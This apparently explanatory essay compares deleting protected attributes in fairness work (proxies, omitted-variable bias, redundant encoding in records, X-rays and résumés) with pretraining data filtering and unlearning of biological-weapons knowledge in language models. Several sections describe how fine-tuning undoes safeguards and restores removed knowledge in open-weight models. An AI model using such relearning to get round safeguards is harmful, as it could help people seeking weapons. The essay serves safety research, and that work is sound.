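# Removing an Input and Removing Its Influence: Proxies, Data Filtering and Unlearning in AI Models

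## Three ways to remove an input from a learning system

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples that a developer collects. Sometimes the developer wants part of this data to have no influence on the result, such as a person's race or sex in a decision where it ought not to count, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Deleting that part can fail to remove its influence, because the remaining data may carry the same information. Researchers who study fairness in automated decisions have long known this, and AI safety researchers now face a version of the same problem with the text from which language models learn.

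Suppose a bank wants a model that estimates how likely a new applicant is to repay a loan, without race playing any part. Its records of past borrowers include each person's income, debts, postcode, surname and race, and whether the person repaid. The bank deletes race from the records before training. This follows the rule, called fairness through unawareness, that a model is fair if a protected attribute such as race is not among its inputs. But the records still include surname and postcode. Where these correlate with race, they are proxies for it, and the model can still treat applicants differently by race.

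The example from AI safety is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that would be of little use to someone planning a biological attack, even if that person could alter the model at will. They filtered out 8.42% of the documents in the main training corpus and trained a model from scratch on the remaining text. For comparison, they trained a model of identical design on the unfiltered text.

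In both cases someone deletes an input and hopes that its effect on the model will go with it. When does it?

The answer depends partly on what gets deleted. In a table with a row for each record and a column for each attribute, the bank deletes the column for race. This removes race from the data on every past borrower and every future applicant, since the finished model has no input for it. Race can then affect the model's output only through the other columns.

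Pretraining data filtering removes selected documents or words from the corpus before training. O'Brien and colleagues remove whole documents, which is like deleting rows from a table, because a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents has no "virology" column to delete. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi, 2026) removes single tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and reports the same reduction in unwanted abilities with less harm to the wanted ones. Unlike the bank's model, a model trained on filtered data can still receive the removed information as input. A user can paste a deleted document into a question, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could make good use of biological information supplied this way.

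Unlearning leaves the training data alone and changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or ability. It appeals to developers mostly because it avoids the expense of retraining. A developer who filters must decide what to leave out before training, and must train again whenever that decision changes. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. With filtering, a company that wanted one version of a model for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another for the public would have to train two models.

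Let $A(D)$ be the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from data $D$. The bank computes $A(D_{-j})$, where $D_{-j}$ is the table without column $j$. A developer who filters computes $A(D \setminus F)$, where $F$ is the set of deleted documents. A developer who uses unlearning starts from $A(D)$, which was trained on all of $F$, and applies an edit $U$, usually hoping that $U(A(D))$ will behave like $A(D \setminus F)$.

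### How a language model learns from text

A language model learns by guessing what comes next. The training program feeds it a passage from the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program compares those probabilities with the token that in fact follows. The guesses come out of a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, the model's weights (also called parameters). After each batch of passages the program nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the real text more probable. Formally, it looks for weights $\theta$ that make

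$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

small, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it on the strength of the tokens before it.

A language model acquires knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. It cannot predict the next word of a virology paper well, for example, unless its weights capture some virology. This knowledge is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, so there is no entry for a given document that a developer could find and erase afterwards. This is why unlearning is hard and why filtering has to come before training.

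Pretraining is the long first stage of this process. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, it ran over 500 billion tokens, followed by a stage of 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialised text. Fine-tuning comes later and uses the same procedure on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to train a model to answer questions politely or refuse dangerous requests. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them.

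A company that keeps its model's weights closed runs the model on its own machines, so it can screen what users send and what the model returns, and it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. People who download them run the model without any screening and can fine-tune it (train it further) on any data, including weapons papers. The developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues survey earlier attempts to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning and conclude that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undo them (a step is one round of adjustment to the weights).

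### Four meanings of "removed"

To judge a removal, one has to define a forget domain, which is the subject a developer wants the model not to know, and a retain domain, which is everything it should still know. For O'Brien and colleagues, the forget domain is knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and ordinary biology belongs to the retain domain. Most of the difficulty is in separating the two, since the virology that helps a researcher design a vaccine can also help someone design a pathogen. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, and found that an over-aggressive filter mainly harmed knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology.

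Researchers can hardly publish a test of real weapons knowledge, so they commonly use WMDP, a multiple-choice test of harmless stand-in knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Experts wrote the questions, including about 1,200 on biology. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% right by guessing, and scores are meaningful only in comparison with that figure. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model just far enough to reach 50%. WMDP also comes with 24,453 documents from the forget domain, which people building filters can use to work out what to look for. A low score on WMDP is good evidence that a model lacks the stand-in facts, but it takes further argument to show that the model would also fail to help a real attacker.

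Even with the domains fixed and a test to hand, a developer who reports having "removed" an ability may mean any of four things.

The least demanding standard is that the model does not show the ability. A model that has learned to refuse meets it, and so does one behind a classifier, a second program that blocks dangerous questions and answers. For example, the two models in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which is for vetted users, has looser ones. Because the weights are identical, Fable has all of Mythos's abilities in biology, even though its safeguards keep users from reaching some of them.

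A stronger claim is that the model lacks the ability altogether, so the knowledge is not in the weights and no wording will bring it out. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory where O'Brien works, explains the appeal: a model that lacks the knowledge to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses.

But a model that never read a fact may still infer it. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts spread across training documents when those facts are not in the prompt. In the bank's case, inference is the only concern, because the model is never given race and recovers its effect from surname and postcode. How much a language model can infer probably depends on the question. One sample question from WMDP is about which mutations turned up in a certain kind of virus experiment, and a model that has not read about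 the results has little information from which to infer them. Another is about the attributes an agent must have to be useful to a bioterrorist. A model with a general knowledge of disease might work out part of that answer, even if its training data included no documents on bioterrorism.

Finally, "removed" can mean that nobody can restore the ability with only a little further training. Relearning is regaining a removed ability through fine-tuning on relevant data, and the tamper resistance of a model with public weights is the amount of further training this takes. Enough good data would teach any model the subject again, so EleutherAI describes its filtered models as resistant to relearning but does not claim that they are robust to it. Its researchers fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of biology papers from the forget domain. They counted the filter as tamper-resistant if the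 WMDP score afterwards was still below that of the unfiltered model, which it was.

A removal can succeed in one of these senses and fail badly in another. When Anthropic and the research company AE Studio tested an unlearning technique, the model stopped showing the knowledge, but a small amount of fine-tuning restored it. This kind of removal might be good enough for a closed model whose screening works, but it is almost useless for an open-weight model, because the people most likely to misuse the knowledge will do the fine-tuning.

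### What developers report

Some companies filter, or have filtered, training data for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), which quotes the card, OpenAI reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for an earlier closed model, GPT-4o. OpenAI named the subject it filtered for, which most developers have not done. But EleutherAI looked at developers' reports of filtering in August 2025 and found that no provider described its filtering method, how much data it had removed, or how the removal had affected the model.

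The 2026 documents have not filled the gap. The part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on training data has one sentence about filtering, and the only purpose it gives is reducing personal information. OpenAI's longer *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a European Union template, states that the text was "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and lists keyword rules and classifiers among the tools OpenAI may use against illegal content. It does not name any field of dangerous knowledge or give the amount of text OpenAI removed.

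Anthropic is about as brief. Its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but its account of the training data doesn't specify what the classification was meant to detect. Anthropic also judges in the card that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. So either Anthropic did not try to filter out this knowledge, or the filtering left enough of it to matter. In both cases, protecting the public depends on the safeguards around the model.

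Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from August 2025, mentions "safety filtering" in a general sentence about data processing. A year later, the corresponding entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to an earlier model's card. Gemma 4 is the more interesting case, since Google publishes its weights. AIAL's *Gemma 4*, an outside assessment of Google's training-data summary for that model, deducts points mainly for high-level answers where the template asks for detail. It also finds the summary almost the same as the one for the closed Gemini 3 Pro family.

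Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who co-wrote the O'Brien paper, gave Fortune two reasons for the silence: competition between the companies and worry about copyright claims. Both seem plausible, and neither has much to do with whether the filters work. Still, an outsider cannot tell from these documents what a filter did to any of these models. That requires a second model that differs only in having been trained on the unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues trained such models for comparison, as did Chen and colleagues, but doing so is affordable only at a modest scale. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion, at least eighteen times as many.

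## How a deleted attribute survives in correlated features

Once the bank has deleted race from its loan records, any model it trains on them satisfies fairness through unawareness. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the other columns, $Y$ the outcome (whether the person repaid) and $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction of $Y$. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) count any function $\hat{Y} = f(X)$ as meeting the rule, as long as $X$ excludes $A$. Varley and Belle (2019) note in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* that this makes the rule extremely simple to satisfy. However, the rule doesn't limit how closely $X$ and $A$ correlate, or how far the average prediction differs between groups.

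### Redundant encoding and redlining

The classic criticism of deleting an attribute is in *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011). An appendix lists kinds of discrimination that a fair system should prevent, including the use of redundant encoding to replace an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. Information is redundantly encoded if it can still be predicted from other data after it is deleted. On Facebook, for example, deleting a man's entries for his sex and the sex he is interested in would almost surely not hide that he is gay, because his friends' entries remain, and an informal study had already used male friends' preferences to predict a man's own. Dwork and colleagues argue that with years of online activity to draw on, group membership may be spread through the whole record, in which case the company could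 not remove it by deleting one more column.

In redlining, the best-known form, a lender refuses or limits its services in certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or are people of colour. The lender does not need to ask an applicant's race, because the address is enough. Redlining can be deliberate, but the same pattern can arise without anyone intending it, and Dwork and colleagues warn that the user, the advertiser and the advertising network may all be unaware of an encoding. When Amazon introduced free same-day delivery, it excluded ZIP codes where most residents were Black in some cities. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, lists this among several cases of harmful bias, but cautions that outsiders often do not know how the systems worked. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued to American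 lawyers that data-driven decisions can discriminate unintentionally, and asked how employment law would treat such cases. By then the technical point was familiar enough that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismissed unawareness in one sentence as ineffective because of redundant encodings.

Deleting the proxies too is difficult because almost everything that helps predict repayment, including income, correlates with race to some degree. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, sees no obvious way to decide how much correlation is too much, or when a feature is relevant enough to keep despite it. And according to Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, a model without the intuitive proxies will use less intuitive ones instead.

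Deleting a proxy can even increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) gives a small simulated example in which two of the three features are proxies for group membership. Removing one proxy and refitting the model raised the measured discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%, because the model then relied more on the other proxy, which took one of its two values in 15% of one group and 75% of the other.

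### How much influence survives

For simple models one can calculate the surviving influence exactly. Statisticians call it omitted-variable bias. Suppose that

$$Y = \alpha + \beta X + \gamma A + \varepsilon,$$

where $X$ is now a single feature and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero whatever the values of $X$ and $A$. A model that receives only $X$ can do no better (in squared error) than predict the average outcome at each value of $X$, which is

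$$E[Y \mid X] = \alpha + \beta X + \gamma\, E[A \mid X].$$

The last term contains whatever $X$ reveals about the group. If the average of $A$ rises in a straight line with $X$, so that $E[A \mid X] = \delta_0 + \delta X$, this becomes

$$E[Y \mid X] = (\alpha + \gamma\delta_0) + (\beta + \gamma\delta)\,X.$$

The weight on $X$ has changed from $\beta$ to $\beta + \gamma\delta$. The difference, $\gamma\delta$, is the omitted-variable bias, which is the effect of $A$ on the outcome multiplied by how steeply $A$ rises with $X$. It is zero only if $A$ makes no difference to the outcome once $X$ is known, or if $X$ does not predict $A$. Ordinary training for accuracy produces the extra weight, even if nobody wants the model to discriminate.

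A hypothetical town of 800 people is split evenly between two postcodes, $X = 0$ and $X = 1$. Each resident belongs to one of two groups, $A = 0$ or $A = 1$. Group 1 makes up a quarter of postcode 0 and three quarters of postcode 1. Each resident's outcome is exactly $1 \cdot X + 4 \cdot A$, so being in group 1 adds four times as much as living in postcode 1.

A model with both inputs learns a weight of 1 on postcode and 4 on $A$. Once $A$ is deleted, the best prediction for each postcode is its average outcome. In the first postcode, 300 people have an outcome of 0 and 100 have an outcome of 4, for an average of 1. In the second, 100 people have an outcome of 1 and 300 have 5, for an average of 4. The best prediction is therefore $1 + 3X$, and the weight on postcode has tripled. The formula gives the same weight, since $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$.

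Deleting $A$ cuts the gap between the groups' average predictions by two thirds. With both inputs, the average is 4.75 for group 1 and 0.25 for group 0, a gap of 4.5. Without $A$, the averages are 3.25 and 1.75, a gap of 1.5. That is still three times the gap that postcode would produce at its true weight of 1. The deletion also causes errors in individual predictions. A member of group 1 who lives in the first postcode, for example, has a true outcome of 4 but gets a prediction of 1, because most people there belong to group 0.

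*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a remedy that keeps the attribute in the model during fitting. The fit then assigns the part of the outcome associated with $A$ to $A$ rather than to postcode. When the model is used, the population average of $A$ replaces each person's own value. In the town that average is 0.5, so the prediction is $X + 4 \times 0.5 = X + 2$. The weight on postcode returns to 1 and the gap falls to 0.5.

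| Model | Prediction | Weight on postcode | Gap between groups | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | $X + 4A$ | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| $A$ deleted | $1 + 3X$ | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fit with $A$, then average | $2 + X$ | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Both deleted | $2.5$ | none | 0 | 5.25 |

The last column shows the effect on accuracy. Fitting and then averaging is less accurate than deleting only $A$, because it does not use the information about group that postcode carries. It is more accurate than deleting both $A$ and postcode, which is the comparison Pope and Sydnor stress.

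An auditor can use the same arithmetic to test for proxies by fitting the model without $A$, refitting it with $A$ and checking whether a feature's weight changes. In the town, the weight on postcode drops from 3 to 1, so postcode was standing in for group. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) suggests that insurers could use this test to meet a New York requirement to show that their pricing variables do not serve as proxies for protected classes. Both the test and the remedy require a record of $A$, so a bank that never collected it can use neither. Likewise, a developer who has deleted documents from a corpus can no longer fit a model with them and subtract their effect.

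### Proxies and legitimate causes

Deleting the attribute helped in the town, but not enough. Kusner and colleagues describe a case where deleting it does harm. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else and have no more accidents. If the insurer sets prices by car colour alone, it satisfies fairness through unawareness but overcharges members of that race. If it fits a model on both colour and race, the insurer can estimate how much of the preference for red comes from race and correct for it.

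In a linear version, let a taste for red be $X = A + U$, where $A$ is race and $U$ is aggressiveness, which has the same average in both groups. Let accidents be $Y = U$. Then $Y = X - A$, so the correct weight on race is $-1$. With race included, the average prediction is the same for both groups. Deleting race creates a gap. Fitting with race and then averaging over it widens the gap further, because the taste for red regains its full weight of 1 with nothing to offset it. Pope and Sydnor's method removes the extra weight that a feature picks up as a proxy, but this does not always treat the groups alike.

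Kusner and colleagues propose their own criterion, counterfactual fairness. A prediction about a person meets it if the prediction would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, allowing for everything that membership would have changed. In the insurance case, a prediction based on car colour alone fails this criterion, while one based on both colour and race passes. But applying the criterion requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about which variables influence which.

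The remaining gap of 0.5 in the town exists because more of group 1 lives in the second postcode, and postcode has an effect of its own. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on why postcode matters. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied more often to the competitive departments, and after adjusting for department their rate was slightly higher than men's. Sex influenced the choice of department, which influenced admission. Someone who accepts that path as fair is treating department as what the paper calls a resolving variable, one that the protected attribute influences in a way we regard as non-discriminatory. The paper keeps the word "proxy" for a correlated feature that should not affect the decision, such as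 a name. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives the example of a model that uses whether someone plays the game Candy Crush. The model uses this only to approximate the person's sex, so nobody could defend it as a resolving variable.

Data alone cannot settle which kind a feature is. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal arrangements can produce identical statistics for the attribute, the features, the outcome and the prediction, even when only one of them involves discrimination. Someone therefore has to judge which kind each feature is and defend that judgement. For the bank, income is probably a legitimate reason to refuse a loan even though it correlates with race, while surname is not.

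Suppose the bank deletes surname for that reason. If employers have treated people differently because of their surnames, surname has already affected income, and its influence reaches the model through the income column. Let $P$ be the proxy and let the feature be $X = \alpha_X A + \beta P + N$, where $N$ collects the other causes. A linear model with weights $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_X$ then predicts

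$$\lambda_P P + \lambda_X X = (\lambda_P + \lambda_X \beta)\,P + \lambda_X(\alpha_X A + N).$$

Deleting $P$ sets $\lambda_P$ to zero and leaves an influence of $\lambda_X\beta$. To cancel it, the bank has to keep surname as an input and set $\lambda_P = -\lambda_X\beta$. Deletion is enough only when $\beta = 0$, meaning the proxy has no effect on the remaining features. Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that deletion is enough in any causal graph where no path leads from the proxy to a feature.

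### Race in medical images

A bank can guess which of its data columns reveal race, but radiologists generally believed that X-rays did not show a patient's race at all. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested this on about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections, along with CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks. They trained standard image-recognition models to predict patients' self-reported race.

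The study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The chest X-ray models identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99. They still scored 0.96 to 0.98 on a collection they had not been trained on, so they were not just recognising the habits of one hospital. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

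The researchers then looked for the feature responsible. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses with an AUC of at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build had an AUC of only 0.65. When the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the image to remove information about bone density, the AUC was still about 0.95. However, a model trained on data with equal rates of disease across the races had an AUC of 0.75, so disease may play some part.

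The models could still predict race from degraded images. Scores stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and were better than chance even at 4 by 4. Noise lowered them to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases a ninth of the image gave almost the same accuracy as the whole. The models could even predict race after a filter had removed broad shapes and kept only fine texture, leaving images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to make such a model "colorblind" by removing the features that encode race, and that developers should instead measure and correct the outcomes for each group.

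This is strong evidence of redundant encoding, but accurate prediction of race from an image corresponds only to a large $\delta$ in the omitted-variable formula. For race to influence a diagnosis, $\gamma$ must also differ from zero, meaning that race helps to predict the diagnostic label even after the model has used the medical content of the image. An earlier version of the study comes somewhat closer to showing this. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze a model trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race. It reached 0.86, so the model had kept information about race without being trained to recognise it. The published tables omit this result, and it does not establish that the diagnoses depended on that information. The published study reports no new disparities and relies on earlier findings that X-ray models miss disease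 more often in Black patients.

Some kinds of image encode race less well. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested demographic prediction on ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, the results did not carry over between institutions, and the predictions seemed to rely on known differences between the patient populations.

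### Group membership in anonymised text

Employers often remove names from applications so that the person or program reading them cannot tell the applicant's sex or ethnicity. A name is a very good proxy, and it becomes a better one as models improve. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) compared language models with the usual statistical method, which infers ethnicity from surname and neighbourhood, on voters in Florida and North Carolina who had stated their race. The best language model was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the older method.

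A résumé can reveal a candidate's ethnicity and gender even after the name is removed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on résumés that had no names or explicit identifiers but included cues such as languages spoken and leisure activities. It measured the models' inferences by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns people to it. The models scored at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender. Almost all the information about ethnicity came from the languages, and when these were also removed, the ethnicity score fell to 0.130. The gender score depended mainly on hobbies and extracurricular activities, and fell to 0.472 without any cues.

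*Beyond the Name* (2026) is evidence that an employer could not hide ethnicity by deleting one more field, such as languages. Its résumés all declared the same languages, so only the rest of the text could differ by group. Models still identified the right group about 76% of the time overall, and every time when the remaining cues were strong. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 9% for the weakest model to 69% for the best. An employer who tested a redaction procedure with a weak model could easily conclude, wrongly, that it worked.

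In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), gender remained strongly predictable from German résumés written by language models, even after the researchers had anonymised the texts and replaced gendered wording with neutral forms. The signal came from a small set of ordinary words that the models used more for one sex than the other, including *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* ("results-oriented"). Ethnicity was only weakly predictable from the same texts.

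Conversations can also reveal attributes that have been deleted from them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) removed users' explicit statements about themselves and asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to infer the missing information. The model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, while always guessing the most common answer would score 0.26 and 0.52. For age it scored 0.51, barely above a conventional classifier's 0.48. Half the time, the first 5% of a user's messages was enough to determine gender or country.

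All this makes it hard to predict what a model can infer from a record just by reading the record. Ethnicity was easy to recover from one set of résumés and hard to recover from another. As with the X-rays, a model's ability to infer a group when asked also does not prove that the inference affects a hiring decision.

### The case for leaving the attribute out

The omitted-variable formula shows that unawareness can work well when proxies are weak, so much of the fairness literature is too harsh in treating it as a beginner's mistake. Suppose that group 1 made up 45% of the first postcode and 55% of the second. With both inputs, the gap between the groups would be 4.1. Deleting $A$ would raise the weight on postcode only from 1 to 1.4 and cut the gap to 0.14, a reduction of about 97%. It would also require no causal model or record of people's race. But it is hard to know whether proxies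 are this weak. Checking features one at a time is not enough, because no single trait that Gichoya and colleagues tested predicted race well, yet the whole image did.

A second defence of unawareness is that the procedure may matter in itself. Barocas and Selbst describe a tension between two theories of anti-discrimination law. The anticlassification theory holds that the law exists to stop decision-makers from sorting people by race or sex, while the antisubordination theory holds that it exists to undo the disadvantage of groups that society has kept down. On the first view, a bank that charges two otherwise identical applicants different rates because of their race has wronged one of them, whatever the effect on the averages, and fairness requires leaving race out of the model. On the second view, the averages matter a great deal, and a gap of 1.5 that comes through postcode is not much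 better than one that comes directly from race. Someone who holds the first view will therefore not be persuaded by the argument that deletion fails to equalise outcomes. Unawareness is also easier to check, because an applicant or a court can read the list of inputs, whereas counterfactual fairness requires them to trust somebody's causal assumptions.

The law may leave no choice. Most of the alternatives use the attribute somewhere. Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity, for example, requires that among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan:

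$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1).$$

The bank cannot check this without knowing $A$. Their method of achieving it also needs each applicant's group at the time of the decision, because it may set different cut-off scores for different groups. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, write that the law usually prohibits such explicit use of the attribute. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, calls this a paradox, because a decision-maker must ignore the attribute to avoid treating people differently by group but must consider it to avoid decisions that fall harder on one group. Cofone proposes altering the training data so that the other features carry less information about the group.

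Another possible compromise is to fit the model with race and then average over it when scoring applicants, so that an applicant's own race never enters the decision. The training records must still include race, which puts privacy at risk. Ferry and colleagues show that an attacker who knows that a model satisfies a fairness constraint can use this knowledge to reconstruct the sensitive attributes of people in its training data more accurately. Some rules exclude the compromise altogether. In a discussion of models that employment services use to sort jobseekers, IZA World of Labor (2021) reports that states complying with privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR have made it unlawful to include gender, age or ethnicity in a statistical model. Read strictly, such a rule would prevent the bank from fitting the model that brings the weight on postcode back down to 1, and from running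 the test that would have revealed the weight of 3.

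## When the argument carries over from features to training documents

Deleting race did not remove its effect on the bank's model, because the model could recover part of that effect from postcode. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) raises the same possibility for language models. Developers might redact every statement of a hazardous fact from the training data and still leave implicit evidence for it, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. Neither that paper nor the fairness literature sets the argument out step by step, but a reconstruction needs three premises:

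1. The retained text carries information about the removed knowledge.
2. The model can extract that information.
3. Extracting it pays, either in training, because it improves the model's predictions, or in use, because it helps to answer someone's question.

If all three conditions hold, the model regains the knowledge. For the bank they hold almost automatically, because postcode correlates with race, even the simplest regression can pick up the correlation, and doing so reduces the model's error whenever race helps to predict repayment (omitted-variable bias again). In a corpus of text, any of the three can fail, depending on the particular fact.

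### How much the retained text reveals

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy $H(K)$ is a reader's uncertainty about some unknown $K$. The mutual information between $K$ and a text $R$ is the average amount by which reading $R$ reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(K;R) = H(K) - H(K \mid R).$$

It is zero if the text has no bearing on $K$ and equals $H(K)$ if the text determines $K$. A fact about a virus is not random, so the probabilities describe a reader who starts out not knowing it.

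Let $K$ be the knowledge a developer wants to remove, $F$ the removed text and $R$ the retained text. A standard identity, the chain rule, splits what the whole corpus reveals about $K$ into two parts:

$$I(K; F, R) = I(K; R) + I(K; F \mid R).$$

The term $I(K;R)$ is the information about $K$ in the retained text alone, and $I(K; F \mid R)$ is the information about $K$ that the removed text adds to the retained text. Filtering removes only the second term.

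Suppose a procedure works at only one of eight temperatures, and a reader has no idea which. The reader's uncertainty is three bits, because $2^3 = 8$. The developer deletes a paper that gives the right temperature, and so contains all three bits. But a retained textbook explains that the material breaks down at the four highest temperatures. That leaves four candidates, or two bits of uncertainty, so the retained text still provides one bit, $I(K;R) = 1$, and deleting the paper removed only two. A model trained on the retained text could guess correctly one time in four instead of one in eight. If a second retained textbook gave the temperature outright, deleting the paper would remove no information about it.

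Therefore, nobody can judge a filter just by what it deleted. A filter also can't always assess documents one at a time. Suppose $K$ is whether two switches are in the same position, and each of two documents gives the position of one switch. If the positions are independent coin tosses, either document alone gives no information about $K$, but together they determine it. Deleting either one would remove the whole bit of information about $K$, yet a classifier that scores each document separately would have no basis for flagging either.

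The number of bits that survive is a poor measure of how much harm they do. In the town with two postcodes, group membership is worth one bit. Deleting the group column removes 0.81 bits, but postcode still reveals the other 0.19, and those preserved a quarter of the gap that group membership itself had caused (1 out of 4). The other 0.5 of the remaining gap was postcode's own effect. The bank's problem concerns averages, so a weak correlation adds up over many applicants. A dangerous procedure may require many details to be right at once. Postcode identifies a resident's group three times in four, and a model with the same accuracy on each of ten independent details would get all ten right about 6% of the time. Partial information is therefore less worrying for such a procedure than in the bank's case, although someone who could test each detail separately would need far fewer attempts.

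Mutual information also limits what any model can infer about $K$ from $R$, because no computation on $R$ can increase its mutual information with $K$ (the data processing inequality). If $I(K;R)$ is zero, and nobody supplies the fact later, even the most capable model can only guess. Birthdays come close to this case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses them as an example of arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn from other data. The open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when it was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as arithmetic.

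Both papers are about why models make things up, but the distinction applies directly to filtering. Deleting every mention of someone's birthday from the training data keeps a model from learning it, but deleting every mention of 17 × 24 = 408 has little effect if the model can still learn to multiply. The DeepSeek example also suggests that a filtered model may give a confident wrong answer when it should say it doesn't know.

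### Information that a model cannot use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an analyst who cannot break the code learns nothing from them.

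Their theory therefore specifies which readers count. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a set of prediction rules, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a certain design. Each rule $f$ gives a probability distribution over $K$, written $f[R]$ if the rule has seen $R$ and $f[\varnothing]$ if it has not. The uncertainty that remains for the best rule in the set is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(K \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](K)\big],$$

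and the usable information is the improvement that $R$ makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to K) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(K \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(K \mid R).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only rules that cannot break the code, the encrypted messages contain almost no usable information.

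*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, the information that one variable makes usable beyond what another already provides. With it, the split between removed and retained text takes the same form as before:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(F, R \to K) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to K) + I_{\mathcal{V}}(F \to K \mid R).$$

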